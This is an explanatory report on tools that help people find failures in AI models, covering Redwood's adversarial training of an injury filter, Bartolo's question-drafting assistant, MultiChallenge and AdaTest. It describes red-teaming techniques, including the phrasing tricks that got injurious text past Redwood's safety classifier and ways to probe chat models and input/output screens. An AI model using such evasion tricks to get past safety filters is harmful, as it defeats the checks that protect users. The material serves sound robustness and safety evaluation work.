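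Redwood collected the breaks in three rounds and retrained the filter after each. In the first round, contractors wrote texts by hand. In the second, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased texts from the first. In the third, contractors used the rewriting tools.

| Round | Texts used for training | Share labelled injurious | Injurious texts (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
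| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
| Rewritten with the tools | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

For the paraphrases, the team showed GPT-3 several worked examples and asked it to change the names and details of a scene but keep the main events and any injury at the end. The team discarded every paraphrase that the filter caught, and continued until it had between five and ten for each original. People only had to label the paraphrases, which is much quicker than writing them, and they read about five for each one that still contained an injury. This produced more successful attacks from the first round with little extra work, but each one reused a contractor's idea.

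The share of valid texts was higher with the tools than by hand, but the tools may not be the reason. During the third round, the team showed contractors how others had labelled their texts. The share of submissions that clearly described an injury rose from 40 percent at the start to 70 percent by the end.

Retraining the filter on the breaks made it harder to attack. Ziegler and colleagues trained every version of the filter on the same number of texts, replacing ordinary excerpts with breaks, to check that the improvement didn't just come from extra data. Contractors with the tools still took twice as long to find each break.

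The team also tested each set of attacks, which had been aimed at one version of the filter, on the other versions. The final version caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier ones. Attacks that beat the final version worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that retraining had introduced few new weaknesses.

But retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The test set contained 2,447 injurious excerpts, and every version of the filter missed two or three of them at its chosen limit. With so few misses, even a large improvement would have been hard to see. Ziegler told Filan that the team had hoped for more here, though in hindsight the result did not surprise him. He called the results as a whole "a little bit disappointing".

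After publication, Redwood acknowledged that its original announcement had been too positive and ran further checks. In one, the team examined how the filter scored rewrites it had not been trained on. Retraining had pushed many of their scores above the limit of about 0.002, which was enough to catch them. But more than 99 percent would have passed a limit of 0.5, so the filter still rated nearly all of them as harmless. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the filter recognising traces of Redwood's own attack tools.

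### Mild breaks and severe ones

Most of the contractors' breaks were not very alarming. In a typical one, a character has just cut someone's throat in the opening. In the fourth sentence, she shrugs and says her companion had made it look so easy the day before. The reader has to infer the new injury, which is the one her companion inflicted the previous day.

One of Redwood's researchers used the same tools for about an hour and produced a far worse example, in which someone is unmistakably hurt. A man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, "though not before suggesting the use of camouflaged ships", and the sentence turns into a list of military supplies. A close variant, which took around 40 minutes to find, scored 0.10 percent, below the limit of 0.18 percent.

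The contractors were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury. A labelling mistake let more of the mild breaks through. For the final test, a misunderstanding with the supplier removed the "Unsure" option, so labellers had to choose between yes and no, and they passed many borderline texts as injuries. This lowers the apparent time per break, and the number of breaks per hour can be high even when the breaks are of little use. Redwood later thought it should have rewarded contractors for the severity of the injury.

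The team guessed that the tools would save far more time on severe breaks than on mild ones, because the researcher needed several passes of substitutions to hide the death among harmless words. This is plausible, but nobody timed the same search without the tools, and the evidence comes from one researcher.

Contractors also used the same tricks repeatedly. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of them, reported that euphemisms and double negatives failed early on. Contractors had more success when they mentioned something that had to happen to prevent an injury and then said it had not happened, or when they described the injury in poetic language. The people who did best had a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI, and the patience to keep trying to make the model fail. A list of substitutes for a word helps only after the writer has thought of a trick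 such as the omitted preventive step.

Redwood updated the target model only once while contractors were using the tools, so a trick that worked once generally kept working. The team came to believe that collecting examples in many small batches and retraining after each would have forced contractors to look for new tricks.

### Why Redwood could not automate the attack

Redwood also tried to replace the human attackers with a language model trained to write the attacks. This was difficult because a program had no reliable way to tell whether a text contained an injury. The team argued that any model better than the filter at detecting injuries should have been used as the filter.

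Ziegler and colleagues tried to get around this by training two filters on somewhat different data and rewarding the attacker for texts on which the filters strongly disagreed, since at least one of them had to be wrong. But the error was often harmless, with a filter flagging an injury where there was none. The attacker also ended up producing very similar texts. The researchers did not pursue the idea far enough to collect rigorous data on it.

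In the interview, Filan objected to the team's argument, saying that an attacker does not need the right answers if it can find texts worth having people label, because the labels give the filter new information. Ziegler agreed that the paper had "a little bit overstated" its case and that such an attacker could be useful for exploring. But he maintained that an attacker built from the same base model as the filter, with no extra data, should not be able to produce failures reliably.

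The argument is weaker when a stronger model is available to do the checking. Even in 2022, GPT-3 could find the death in a close variant of the researcher's text when told to work through it step by step, though not when asked directly. A developer may have good reasons, such as cost or delay, not to run its strongest model on every message, and still be able to use it to check a few thousand suspected breaks. The same model could remove words that take out the injury from a substitution list before the writer sees it. People would still have to check the borderline cases, which in Redwood's experience include many of the breaks.

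### Using these tools on today's chat models

Outsiders who attack a hosted chat model don't have its gradients, so they have to find the important words by deleting them one at a time. This takes one extra run per word, or 500 for a 500-word prompt. Deleting whole sentences takes fewer runs but locates the important words less precisely.

The lack of a score is a bigger obstacle. Redwood's writers could tell from the score whether each edit helped, but a chat model returns only text. A tester can run the same prompt many times and count the failures, but ranking 30 candidate words with 20 answers each takes 600 answers for one click. Even 20 answers per word are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent. If the model refuses every time, all 30 words tie at zero and can't be ranked.

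The developer of a chat model, or anyone testing a model whose weights are public, can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular forbidden answer, even if it never gives that answer, and can compute gradients of that likelihood. With this information, both of Redwood's aids work much as they did in 2022.

Word highlighting and ranked substitutions carry over most directly to the classifiers that some companies use to screen a chat model's inputs and outputs. Such a classifier scores each text against a limit, as the story filter did. A company that wants to know how its own screen fails can easily show its testers the score, compute the highlights and rank substitutions. It can also use a current language model to suggest whole phrases instead of single tokens, which was one of the extensions Redwood had in mind.

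Many failures of chat models come from the situation a prompt sets up or from how a conversation develops, and swapping one word for another does little to explore those. Newer tools for testing chat models therefore tend to rewrite the whole prompt, like the persona tool that Deng and colleagues described in 2026. Word-by-word feedback seems to have lasted longer for texts whose difficulty depends on their exact wording, such as quiz questions. *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing* (2024) returned to quiz questions several years after *Trick Me If You Can*.

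For a team with access to scores, whether to build the tools depends mainly on how much searching it plans to do. At Redwood's gain of 1.5 against the baseline filter, 400 hours of assisted searching would save the 200 hours spent on building. At a gain of 1.2, near the bottom of the range, it would take 1,000 hours. Supplying people with starting texts takes almost no building, so it makes sense to do that first and time the searches before adding the rest.

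## Generated drafts that the person edits

Substitution lists help people reword an existing text, whereas the generative annotation assistant that Bartolo and colleagues built in 2021 writes the first draft. The worker marks an answer in a passage, and the assistant suggests a question for the worker to accept, edit or replace. Bartolo and colleagues wanted the benefits of training on adversarial questions without the extra cost of collecting them.

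They worked on extractive question answering, in which a model answers a question by copying a phrase from a passage. The task suits a drafting tool because software can compare the target's answer with the phrase the person marked and immediately flag a possible failure.

### From a marked answer to a finished question

In an invented example, the passage reads: "The harbour bridge opened in 1931 and closed in 1968, after inspectors found cracks. The ferry that the bridge had put out of business returned the following spring." The worker marks "1968", and the assistant's text generator drafts "When did the harbour bridge close?" Almost any model can answer that by finding the date nearest "closed". The worker changes the question to "What was the last year in which people could cross the harbour without a boat?" The target now has to infer that crossing without a boat means using the bridge,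 and it may wrongly answer 1931.

Here the generator wrote a question that fits the answer, and the worker made it difficult. A better generator might have drafted the difficult version itself. How often a generator does so depends on its training data and on which of its drafts the worker sees.

### What the generator learns from

Bartolo and colleagues trained generators on ordinary questions, adversarial questions, or both. The ordinary questions came from SQuAD, a large collection that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages without trying to fool a model. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) cite an earlier finding that a model can often answer SQuAD questions by picking a phrase of the right type near the question's key words in the passage. A generator trained on SQuAD will tend to write such questions.

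The adversarial questions came from *Beat the AI*, for which Bartolo and colleagues collected 36,000 examples against three progressively stronger models. Training a generator on these exposes it to questions that worked against earlier models. But people wrote those questions by hand, so a team starting on a new task will not have such a collection.

The model that the assistant's users tried to fool had already been trained on machine-written adversarial questions, which is one reason they so rarely succeeded. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo, 2021) reports that adding such questions to a model's training cut the share of attempts in which crowdworkers fooled it from 17.6 to 8.8 percent.

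### Which draft the worker sees

A generator can write many questions for one answer, so the software has to choose which to show. Bartolo and colleagues tried three orderings.

| Ordering | Draft that comes first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The one the generator considers most probable | Tends to be easy |
| Error | The one on which the target's answer differs most from the marked answer | Favours faulty questions |
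| Uncertainty | The one on which the target has least confidence in its answer | Misses confident mistakes |

If software looks for failures by sorting drafted questions by the target model's error, it can put bad questions first, because it can't distinguish a wrong answer from a bad question. Suppose the worker marks "1968" as the answer and the generator drafts "When did the ferry return?" The target correctly answers "the following spring", but that doesn't match "1968", so the software moves the bad draft to the top.

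The better the target model is, the larger the share of faulty drafts on the list. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts don't fit their marked answers. If the target disagrees with the marked answer on 90 of those and on 2 percent of the good drafts, the top of the list will contain 90 faulty questions and 18 real failures, so five in six will be faulty. With a stronger target that fails on only 0.5 percent of the good drafts, it would contain 90 faulty questions and four or five real failures. Improving the generator helps a lot. If only 20 of the 1,000 drafts were faulty, the list for the original target would contain 18 faulty questions and about 20 real failures.

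Uncertainty ordering partly avoids this problem, because a target that answers the ferry question correctly will usually be confident, which places the draft low on the list. But an ambiguous question can still leave the target uncertain and so appear at the top.

Bartolo and colleagues also tested having the software suggest the answer as well as the question. This saves the worker from searching the passage for a promising phrase, and it lets the software look for failures across the whole passage instead of drafting questions about one phrase the worker picked. The worker then mostly checks and improves the drafts.

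### What the trial found

The study collected 2,000 validated examples in each of 20 settings, two of which had no assistant. Most were questions that the target model answered correctly, because the team wanted training data as well as questions that the model got wrong.

The table compares the best assisted setting with the two unassisted ones.

| Setting | Seconds per validated break | Breaks per hour | Person-hours per 100 breaks |
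|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, no assistant | 11,537 | 0.31 | 320 |
| Adversarial questions, no assistant | 4,863 | 0.74 | 135 |
| Best setting with the assistant | 668 | 5.4 | 19 |

In the best assisted setting, people found breaks 7.3 times as fast as the unassisted adversarial group. This is far more than the 1.5- to 1.7-fold gain that Redwood measured for its rewriting tools, but Redwood's contractors had spent much longer learning to attack their target. If the 1,931 workers in this trial were divided evenly among the settings, each setting had about 97 people, who contributed around 20 examples each. Only 1.86 percent of the unassisted adversarial group's examples, or about 37 in 2,000, were validated breaks, so most of those workers can't have found any. A generator that supplies ideas should help beginners most, and the trial doesn't show how much it would help someone who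 already has good ideas.

The baseline of 1.86 percent may also have been unusually low. Bartolo had reported a rate nearly five times as high, 8.8 percent, for unassisted workers against a model with similar training. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have recruited and instructed their workers differently. Still, a team with skilled adversaries shouldn't expect to multiply its output by seven.

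Chance adds more uncertainty. If breaks arrived independently, a fivefold rise from 37 breaks to about 186 would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 3.5 to 7 times. The best of many settings also likely benefited from some luck, and would probably do a little worse if repeated.

### Two headline gains from different settings

In their abstract, Bartolo and colleagues report that the assistant made annotation over 30 percent faster and raised the fooling rate (the share of examples that are validated breaks) more than fivefold. These two gains come from different settings, so a team should not expect one setup to achieve both gains in full.

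The two gains can't simply be multiplied, because the speed-up refers to the median time per example, while the time needed per break depends on the mean. Their product, 5 ÷ 0.7 or about 7.1, just happens to be close to the 7.3 measured in the best setting. The unassisted adversarial group's mean was about 90 seconds per example. If no setting raised the fooling rate more than sixfold, people in the best setting averaged at most 75 seconds. They therefore saved some time on each example, but most of the gain came from fooling the model more often.

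Some versions of the assistant slowed people down. When the software put the target's errors first but left workers to choose the answers, the workers took longer per example than people with no assistant. Faulty drafts are a likely reason, since a worker who gets a question that doesn't fit the answer has to find the problem and fix or replace the question. Adding suggested answers brought the time back down.

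A slower setting can still be worth using. If workers took 50 percent longer per example but each example was three times as likely to be a break, they would find twice as many breaks per hour. The same setting would be a poor choice for a team that needs 10,000 varied training questions and doesn't mind if the target already answers most of them correctly.

### What the questions did in training

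Bartolo and colleagues tested whether assisted questions were also useful for training. They trained question-answering models on the data from each setting and compared the models' F1 scores, which measure the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one. If the correct answer is "Treaty of Paris" and the model gives "Treaty of Paris in 1783", three of the model's five words are correct (60 percent), and its answer includes all three words of the correct answer (100 percent). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, which is 75.

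The evaluation used the three adversarial test sets from *Beat the AI*, each collected against a different model. On the sets collected against the stronger models, training on 2,000 assisted examples improved scores by up to 6.1 points over training on the unassisted adversarial data.

The assisted settings, however, scored below the unassisted adversarial baseline on the set collected against the weakest model. They also did worse on MRQA, a group of question-answering datasets from other sources that tests how well a model answers questions unlike those in its training data. The abstract's claim of better performance on "a variety of question answering tasks" is true of the harder sets, but a developer who cares about unfamiliar questions would have done better without the assistant.

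The assisted data may have contained too few ordinary questions. When Bartolo and colleagues mixed SQuAD questions into the training data, much of the shortfall on the easier adversarial set disappeared. Any team that already has ordinary data can easily do the same.

Another possible explanation is the generators' training data. Some generators had trained on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI*, which came from the same collection effort as the adversarial test sets. Their drafts could pass on the habits of the people who wrote those questions, which would help on test questions by the same writers but do little for MRQA. Comparing a model trained on the assisted data with one trained directly on the generator's training questions would test this. If the second model did as well, the new workers would have added little.

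The comparison also fixed the number of examples at 2,000, but teams are usually limited by money. If an assistant cuts the mean time per example by 30 percent, the same budget buys about 2,860 examples. The extra 860 might make up some of the loss on unfamiliar questions, or they might be more of the same kind. A trial with equal hours instead of equal numbers of examples would show which.

### Does a high fooling rate mean diverse questions?

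Bartolo and colleagues treat the fooling rate partly as a sign of diversity. This is somewhat reasonable, because the target model had already been trained on ordinary, adversarial and machine-written questions, so a question that fools it probably differs from most of those.

But a set of questions can differ from the target's training data and still be full of near-repeats. If the target can't count events in a passage, a worker who discovers this can write 100 counting questions and fool it 100 times. The fooling rate would be the same if the questions exposed 100 separate weaknesses. An assistant that prioritizes questions the target gets wrong could make such repetition more common, because it will keep offering whatever kind of question worked before.

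The training results also count against the idea. If a higher fooling rate meant more diverse questions, and diverse questions helped a model handle unfamiliar ones, training on the assisted data should have led to better MRQA scores. Instead, the scores fell while the fooling rate rose up to fivefold. Difficulty may be part of the reason. A model may learn less about ordinary language from 2,000 hard questions than from 2,000 easier ones, even if both sets are equally varied. The assisted questions therefore weren't necessarily repetitive, but a high fooling rate doesn't guarantee broad coverage.

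### Drafts from newer language models

Developers no longer have to train a special generator, because a general-purpose language model can draft questions from instructions. The idea of having people revise more and write less was already spreading when *WANLI* (2022) argued that revising and evaluating machine-written examples made better use of workers' abilities than writing from scratch.

The closest recent counterpart to the 2021 trial's timing comparison is in *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI. The paper presents a test built from conversations in which models forget an instruction, overlook something the user said earlier, confuse versions of a document or contradict themselves. To generate drafts, one model planned a conversation, another played the user, and a third, drawn at random from six leading models, replied. If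 the planner detected a failure, the software saved the conversation for a person to edit. Otherwise the planner changed its strategy and continued, up to a set number of turns.

People took an average of 73.6 minutes to finish an example from one of these drafts and 154.4 minutes to write one from scratch. They therefore produced 2.1 times as many examples an hour with drafts (0.82 instead of 0.39). An example counted only if at least three of the six models failed on it and it passed two layers of review by people who had not written it, a stricter standard than in most earlier work. For the 273 conversations in the final test, drafts would save about 370 hours, not counting the time and money needed to build and run the drafting system. The comparison uses two averages, so it's hard to say how much the gain would vary between groups of editors.

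Every draft that reached an editor had already made a model fail, much like the error-ordered drafts that slowed workers in 2021, but these drafts saved time. The planner checked each failure against a written description of the target weakness instead of comparing two phrases, which probably removed many false alarms. The drafts also spared editors more work, because writing a long conversation by hand is much more laborious than writing one question.

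Editors changed about a quarter of the text, yet they still needed nearly half the time. Much of their work was reading conversations that averaged over 1,200 words, deciding whether the six models had failed fairly, and writing yes-or-no questions for grading future answers. Better drafts would reduce the rewriting but would not reduce most of this other work.

When a draft needs little checking, the time a person spends on it is more closely related to how much they edit. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied volunteers who edited descriptions of videos for blind viewers. They kept 93 percent of the better drafts and 67 percent of the weaker ones, and the correlation between how much a volunteer contributed and how long they spent was 0.71. Writing questions from a short passage is probably more like this task, while testing long conversations is more like the work in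 *MultiChallenge*.

### Drafts that are good but too easy

Current models write fluent questions, but people still reject or repair many of them. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) used eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to draft questions about indirect and playful comments on Chinese websites. Reviewers judged 74.0 percent of 6,395 drafts usable or repairable and removed the rest for faults such as invented details, more than one defensible answer, or an answer that a reader could guess without the context. Faults in 26 percent of drafts would cause serious problems for error ordering if nothing else screened them.

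Even valid drafts may be of little use to a person trying to make a model fail. Gill and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two reading tests, one about negation and one about numbers. After they had revised the prompts many times, 72.8 percent of the negation questions and 88.7 percent of the number questions were valid. Researchers who compared the generated questions with the human-written originals often preferred the generated ones because they followed the instructions more closely.

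The generated questions were nevertheless easier for models. On the number questions, all five models that Gill and colleagues tested scored between 17 and 24 F1 points higher on the generated version. On the negation questions, the difference ranged from almost nothing to 14 percentage points. The people who wrote the originals had interpreted the instructions more freely, which may explain some of the difficulty. A team that chooses a generator by asking reviewers which drafts they like could end up with one that writes tidy questions the model being tested can already answer.

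GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2024, and newer models can write harder questions, but asking for hard questions doesn't guarantee getting them. *RAGCap-Bench* (2025) guided its question writers with known errors, and a later filter still removed 70 to 85 percent of the drafts, many because they were too easy. The filter gave each multiple-choice question to several models and discarded it if they all chose the same option. This removes easy questions with little effort, but it also removes questions that every model gets wrong in the same way, which are the ones a human adversary would most like to find. A team can catch these by having a person or a stronger model check a sample of the unanimous answers.

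Editing can make generated questions harder. In *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024), models drafted problems that combined two distinct mathematical skills, and graduate students looked for promising ones, often those that the models had answered incorrectly. The students edited 130 of the 210 question-and-answer pairs they kept. Some edits fixed typos or ambiguities, or made an impossible problem solvable, but the students also looked for small changes that would make a problem much harder.

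In *DisastQA* (2026), a test about disaster management, people revised 35 percent of the multiple-choice drafts and 30 percent of the open questions. About a quarter of the multiple-choice drafts had wrong options that were too easy to rule out. An editor can often make a multiple-choice question harder by replacing one bad option without rewriting the question.

### Choices for a team building an assistant

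A team has to decide how finished the drafts should be. For *Audio MultiChallenge*, a spoken version of *MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) gave contributors short plans instead of scripts. Each plan described a trick that had made a model fail, and contributors were told to put it in their own words, add conditions or change the subject. This kept the pauses and self-corrections of natural speech, which a script would have removed. Contributors used a plan in 65 percent of the conversations they attempted. Gosai and colleagues didn't time people working without plans, so the plans' effect on speed is unknown. A plan leaves the person more to write than a full draft does, but it may suit a team that wants varied wording.

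It makes sense to screen full drafts for faults before looking for difficult ones. A separate model can answer each drafted question from the passage without seeing the marked answer, and the software can hold back drafts where the two answers differ. Ordering the remaining drafts by the target model's errors should then waste much less of the worker's time. The screening model must be better at the task than the target, or the software will hold back real failures too. If no such model is available, ordering by uncertainty is safer, and ordering by likelihood is enough when the team mainly wants many valid questions.

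Suggested answers need more care when the answer is a matter of judgement. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in quotations from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make them faster. People without suggestions took 54.3 seconds per quotation, and those who saw suggestions from GPT-4 took between 66 and 79, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for the difference. People adopted the suggestions so often that the overall pattern of labels changed. The models' scores rose when Schroeder and colleagues used those labels to grade them.

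A human adversary who accepts the assistant model's answer too readily could record a correct response from the target model as a failure, or miss a real failure because both models made the same mistake. This risk is smaller in extractive question answering, where anyone can find the answer phrase in the passage, than in tests of whether a reply is offensive. In both cases, validators should give their own answer before they see the one attached to the question.

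The team should also keep every draft with the version the person submitted, and record whether the person accepted, edited or discarded it. If people discard most drafts, the generator is probably wasting their time. If they accept nearly all of them, they may have stopped thinking about how the target fails, and the team could try sending drafts straight to validators and giving its adversaries harder work. The edited drafts, paired with their submitted versions, are the most useful part of the record because they show what a person added to turn an easy question into one that makes the target fail. The team can use these pairs as examples for the next generator.

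## Test cases proposed by a model and selected by a person

AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg built at Microsoft, proposes up to 150 test cases at a time, and the person mostly selects from them instead of editing them. Bartolo and colleagues' assistant drafted one question at a time for the worker to edit.

### One round of AdaTest

A test in AdaTest is an input with an expectation about the output. The expectation may specify the right answer, rule out a wrong one, or require the model being tested to treat two inputs alike. For a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, neutral or negative, a test might be the sentence "I am a racial minority" with the expectation that the classifier won't call it negative. The software computes a failure score, such as the classifier's confidence in the negative label. People organize the tests into topics and subtopics.

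A round goes like this:

1. The person opens a topic that holds a few tests. The target may pass all of them.
2. The software picks seven tests, favouring high failure scores, and lists them in a prompt for the assistant model, which was GPT-3 in the published studies. The highest-scoring tests go last, where they influence the model most.
3. The assistant model continues the list, usually 25 to 150 separate times, and writes one new test each time.
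4. The software runs the new tests on the target and sorts them by failure score.
5. The person reads the top few, adds the valid ones to the topic or a new subtopic, and ignores the rest.
6. The accepted tests become candidates for the next prompt.

In one session, Ribeiro and Lundberg began with sentences about identity that Microsoft's commercial classifier handled correctly. The first batch of suggestions included "I am a racial minority" and "I am tired of being silenced". The classifier labelled both negative, which was correct only for the second. Both had high failure scores, so only a person could tell that the first was a failure and the second a bad test.

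### How small steps reach a confident error

The loop can start from tests that the target model passes and still lead to one that it clearly fails. One participant in a later study accepted these four suggestions in turn while testing how a sentiment classifier handled negation.

| Step | Accepted test | Classifier's confidence that it is positive |
|---|---|---|
| First | "This is not good" | 0 |
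| Second | "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | 0.28 |
| Third | "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | 0.60 |
| Fourth | "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | 0.94 |

The classifier labels the first sentence correctly with high confidence. In the second, "didn't" is further from "good", and the classifier is slightly less confident. This moves the sentence up the list, and the person keeps it because it is clearly a complaint. With that sentence in its prompt, the assistant model writes more with the same structure but other foods and adverbs. Some score higher, and the person keeps one. The fourth sentence is still a complaint, but the classifier labels it as praise with near certainty.

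The person only had to recognise each sentence as a complaint, without working out why the sentence about eggs did better than the one about pizza. AdaTest's assistant rewrites the whole sentence, so it can change several words at once, which Redwood's substitution list could not.

The climb depends on a graded score. If the target returned only a label, the first two sentences would both count as passes, and the software could not rank the second above the first. The loop could then start climbing only after finding a failure by chance.

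### Ten experts and CheckList

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList, an earlier tool from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). A CheckList user writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and the software fills the gaps with every combination of words from the user's lists. An assistant model can suggest words for a gap. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the user sorts them by sentiment. Three negations, four verbs and five things make 60 tests, all with the same structure.

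Ten people with experience in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model that suggested the next word of a sentence. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes, covering every topic with both tools in random order. They started each task with four tests that the model passed. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with the other tool, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates. The gain was similar for every topic. Someone found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

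The failures suggest why templates did worse. The classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral, an error that a template written in the past tense would miss. The same classifier had failed 0 to 4 percent of the time in CheckList's published tests on similar topics.

The comparison left out what may be CheckList's most useful part, its list of language abilities worth testing, such as handling negation, typos or the order of events. In their own study, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours, including instructions, to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six had no help, six had the list, and six had the list plus templates and word suggestions.

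| Average per person | No help | List only | List, templates and word suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests created | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

With the list alone, participants found 2.5 times as many bugs. Adding templates and word suggestions produced about 40 times as many examples per test but an average of only 0.7 more bugs. With six people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but another person who re-rated them got nearly the same totals.

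Everyone in the AdaTest study was told what to test, so nobody could benefit from the list. The fivefold gain is therefore in finding failures within a topic someone else has chosen.

### Twenty-four non-experts and the order of the tools

Ribeiro and Lundberg also recruited 24 people with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative, to look for political comments that a commercial toxicity detector wrongly flagged as toxic. For each political side, participants spent five minutes in an interface that updated the detector's score at every keystroke, then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

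People always used AdaTest second, after spending five minutes learning which comments the detector flagged, so some of that gain may come from practice. In the live-score interface, people's results improved by a factor of 2.5 between their first political topic and their second, which Ribeiro and Lundberg treat as a loose upper limit on the effect of practice. If practice had that full effect, the tool's own gain would be 10 ÷ 2.5, or about fourfold.

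The 2.5 is a rough figure. People also used AdaTest for ten minutes between the two live-score sessions, so by the second one they had more practice than anyone had when first opening AdaTest. But they had practised on the other side's opinions, which may have helped them less than practice on the same topic.

Counting failures per minute only partly corrects for AdaTest's longer sessions. People need a minute or two to get their first ideas, and that takes up a larger share of five minutes than of ten. AdaTest's later rounds also build on its earlier ones, so a longer session may have a higher average rate. Fatigue would lower AdaTest's rate, but probably not by much in a quarter of an hour. The design makes the tenfold figure more likely to be too high than too low.

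Six more people then checked whether they could imagine posting the comments written for their own political side. They approved comments twice as often when the writer shared their politics as when the writer was pretending to. A team that wants to know how a moderation system treats a group should therefore recruit testers from that group, because an outsider with a fast tool will mostly produce more bad tests.

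A bilingual speaker without technical training had similar success with other kinds of model. This person spent 20 minutes on each task, split between the two interfaces, and found 32 gender errors in English-to-Portuguese translation with AdaTest and four without it. In software that picks out people's names in text, the person found 16 failures with AdaTest and none without it. The translation failures found with AdaTest were also more varied, with 30 subjects and 27 predicates. The person's own attempts combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about family and jobs.

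### Why selecting is faster than writing

With a word-level tool, the person still invents the situation and writes most of the text. In AdaTest, a model does both, and the person only judges the result. Suppose someone can write two tests a minute and one in ten makes the target fail, so they find 0.2 failures a minute. If they can read and judge ten proposed tests a minute, and one in ten is again a valid failure, they find one failure a minute. They find failures five times as fast because they read tests instead of writing them, even though the proposed tests are no better than their own.

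Sorting the tests so that likely failures come first increases the share of useful tests a person reads. If a batch of 100 contains ten valid failures and the software places them all in the top 30, a person who reads only those 30 finds a failure in one of every three tests instead of one in ten. In practice, people also spend time organising tests and choosing where to go next, which lowers the number of failures they find per hour.

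These gains are larger than the factors of 1.5 to 1.7 that Redwood measured, but the tasks were also much easier. Rastogi and colleagues put AdaTest's rate in the earlier studies at 36 to 120 failures an hour, while Redwood's contractors found 2.3 to 4.6 an hour with their tools. A person can tell in a few seconds that a short sentence is a complaint, but Redwood's labellers disagreed about one adversarial text in ten. Selecting saves less time when each proposal takes long to judge, which may be why ready-made drafts only doubled the speed of the editors who worked on long conversations for *MultiChallenge*.

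### How much the feedback adds

Part of AdaTest's gain comes from having ready-made tests, and part from adapting each round to the last. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of what the adapting contributes. It introduces AdaVision, a version of the tool for images, which searches five billion captioned images instead of generating tests. The person types a topic such as "stop sign" and marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic. The next search combines the topic's name with up to three earlier images, mostly failures, so it returns more pictures like the ones the model got wrong.

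Forty people used the full tool for 15 or 20 minutes and a reduced version for the same time, in random order and on different objects or places. The reduced version also fetched images, but only by the topic's name. People found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. The researchers told them to leave a topic after eight or ten failures, so that nobody could keep raising their count with one topic. With the full tool, 28 people reached that limit on at least one topic and 12 on two or more, compared with 16 and 1 with the reduced version.

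The reduced version also lacked topic suggestions and automatic sorting, so the twofold gain includes any effect of those features. If adaptation helps about as much with text, the rest of AdaTest's fivefold gain, a factor of about 2.5, would come from supplying the tests. A trial of AdaTest with its feedback switched off would test this estimate.

Results from a software team at a large company are weaker evidence that feedback matters for text. According to Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs*, the team had spent three months using CheckList and extra training data from GPT-3 to improve a model that finds tasks in meeting notes. The model's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed tasks and false alarms, was 0.66. Four hours of testing and retraining with AdaTest raised it to 0.77. AdaTest also used GPT-3, so a better text generator can't explain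 the improvement.

Gao and colleagues also show what the person adds. They collected new images for topics that people had found with AdaVision, and a strong image classifier got 28 percent of the images wrong. For topics from two versions of an automatic method, which groups a model's errors and writes a caption for each group, the classifier got 7 and 9 percent wrong. Those averages exclude captions that made no sense or missed the subject, which were a third of the captions from one version and over 60 percent from the other.

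### Letting the person steer

In AdaTest, the person steers the assistant model mainly by accepting tests, and can't tell it directly what to look for. Rastogi and colleagues extended the tool into AdaTest++, which lets the person make requests in plain language. They watched six experts at work and turned the experts' habits into fill-in prompts, such as a request for a test in a given style that refers to a given subject.

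Six practitioners at a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Those testing a commercial sentiment classifier found 27.6 failures on average, and those testing a question-answering bot found 19.6, or roughly 0.8 a minute overall. The assistant model wrote 80 percent of the failing tests for the classifier and 64 percent for the bot. Direct requests to the assistant model made it easy to try one idea in several contexts. One practitioner suspected that the classifier labelled any explanation of a stigmatised situation as negative, requested sentences that explained a situation and mentioned someone's criminal history, and found eight failures.

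The rate is within the range for the original AdaTest, although these practitioners also had to create and organise topics. The study had no comparison group, and the practitioners judged their own results, so it can't show whether the extra control made anyone faster. The choice of topics depended a lot on the person. Only two of the 27 topics the six practitioners created overlapped, and one person tested arithmetic because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby.

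### Proposing what to test

Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, had a language model propose the topics. The person gives their tool, Weaver, a subject such as "online toxicity". Weaver asks the model about it using 25 standard relations, including what types there are, what motivates it and where it happens. This produces a large tree of concepts, from which Weaver first shows ten. It looks for the set G that maximises

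w_E(G) + α · w_V(G)

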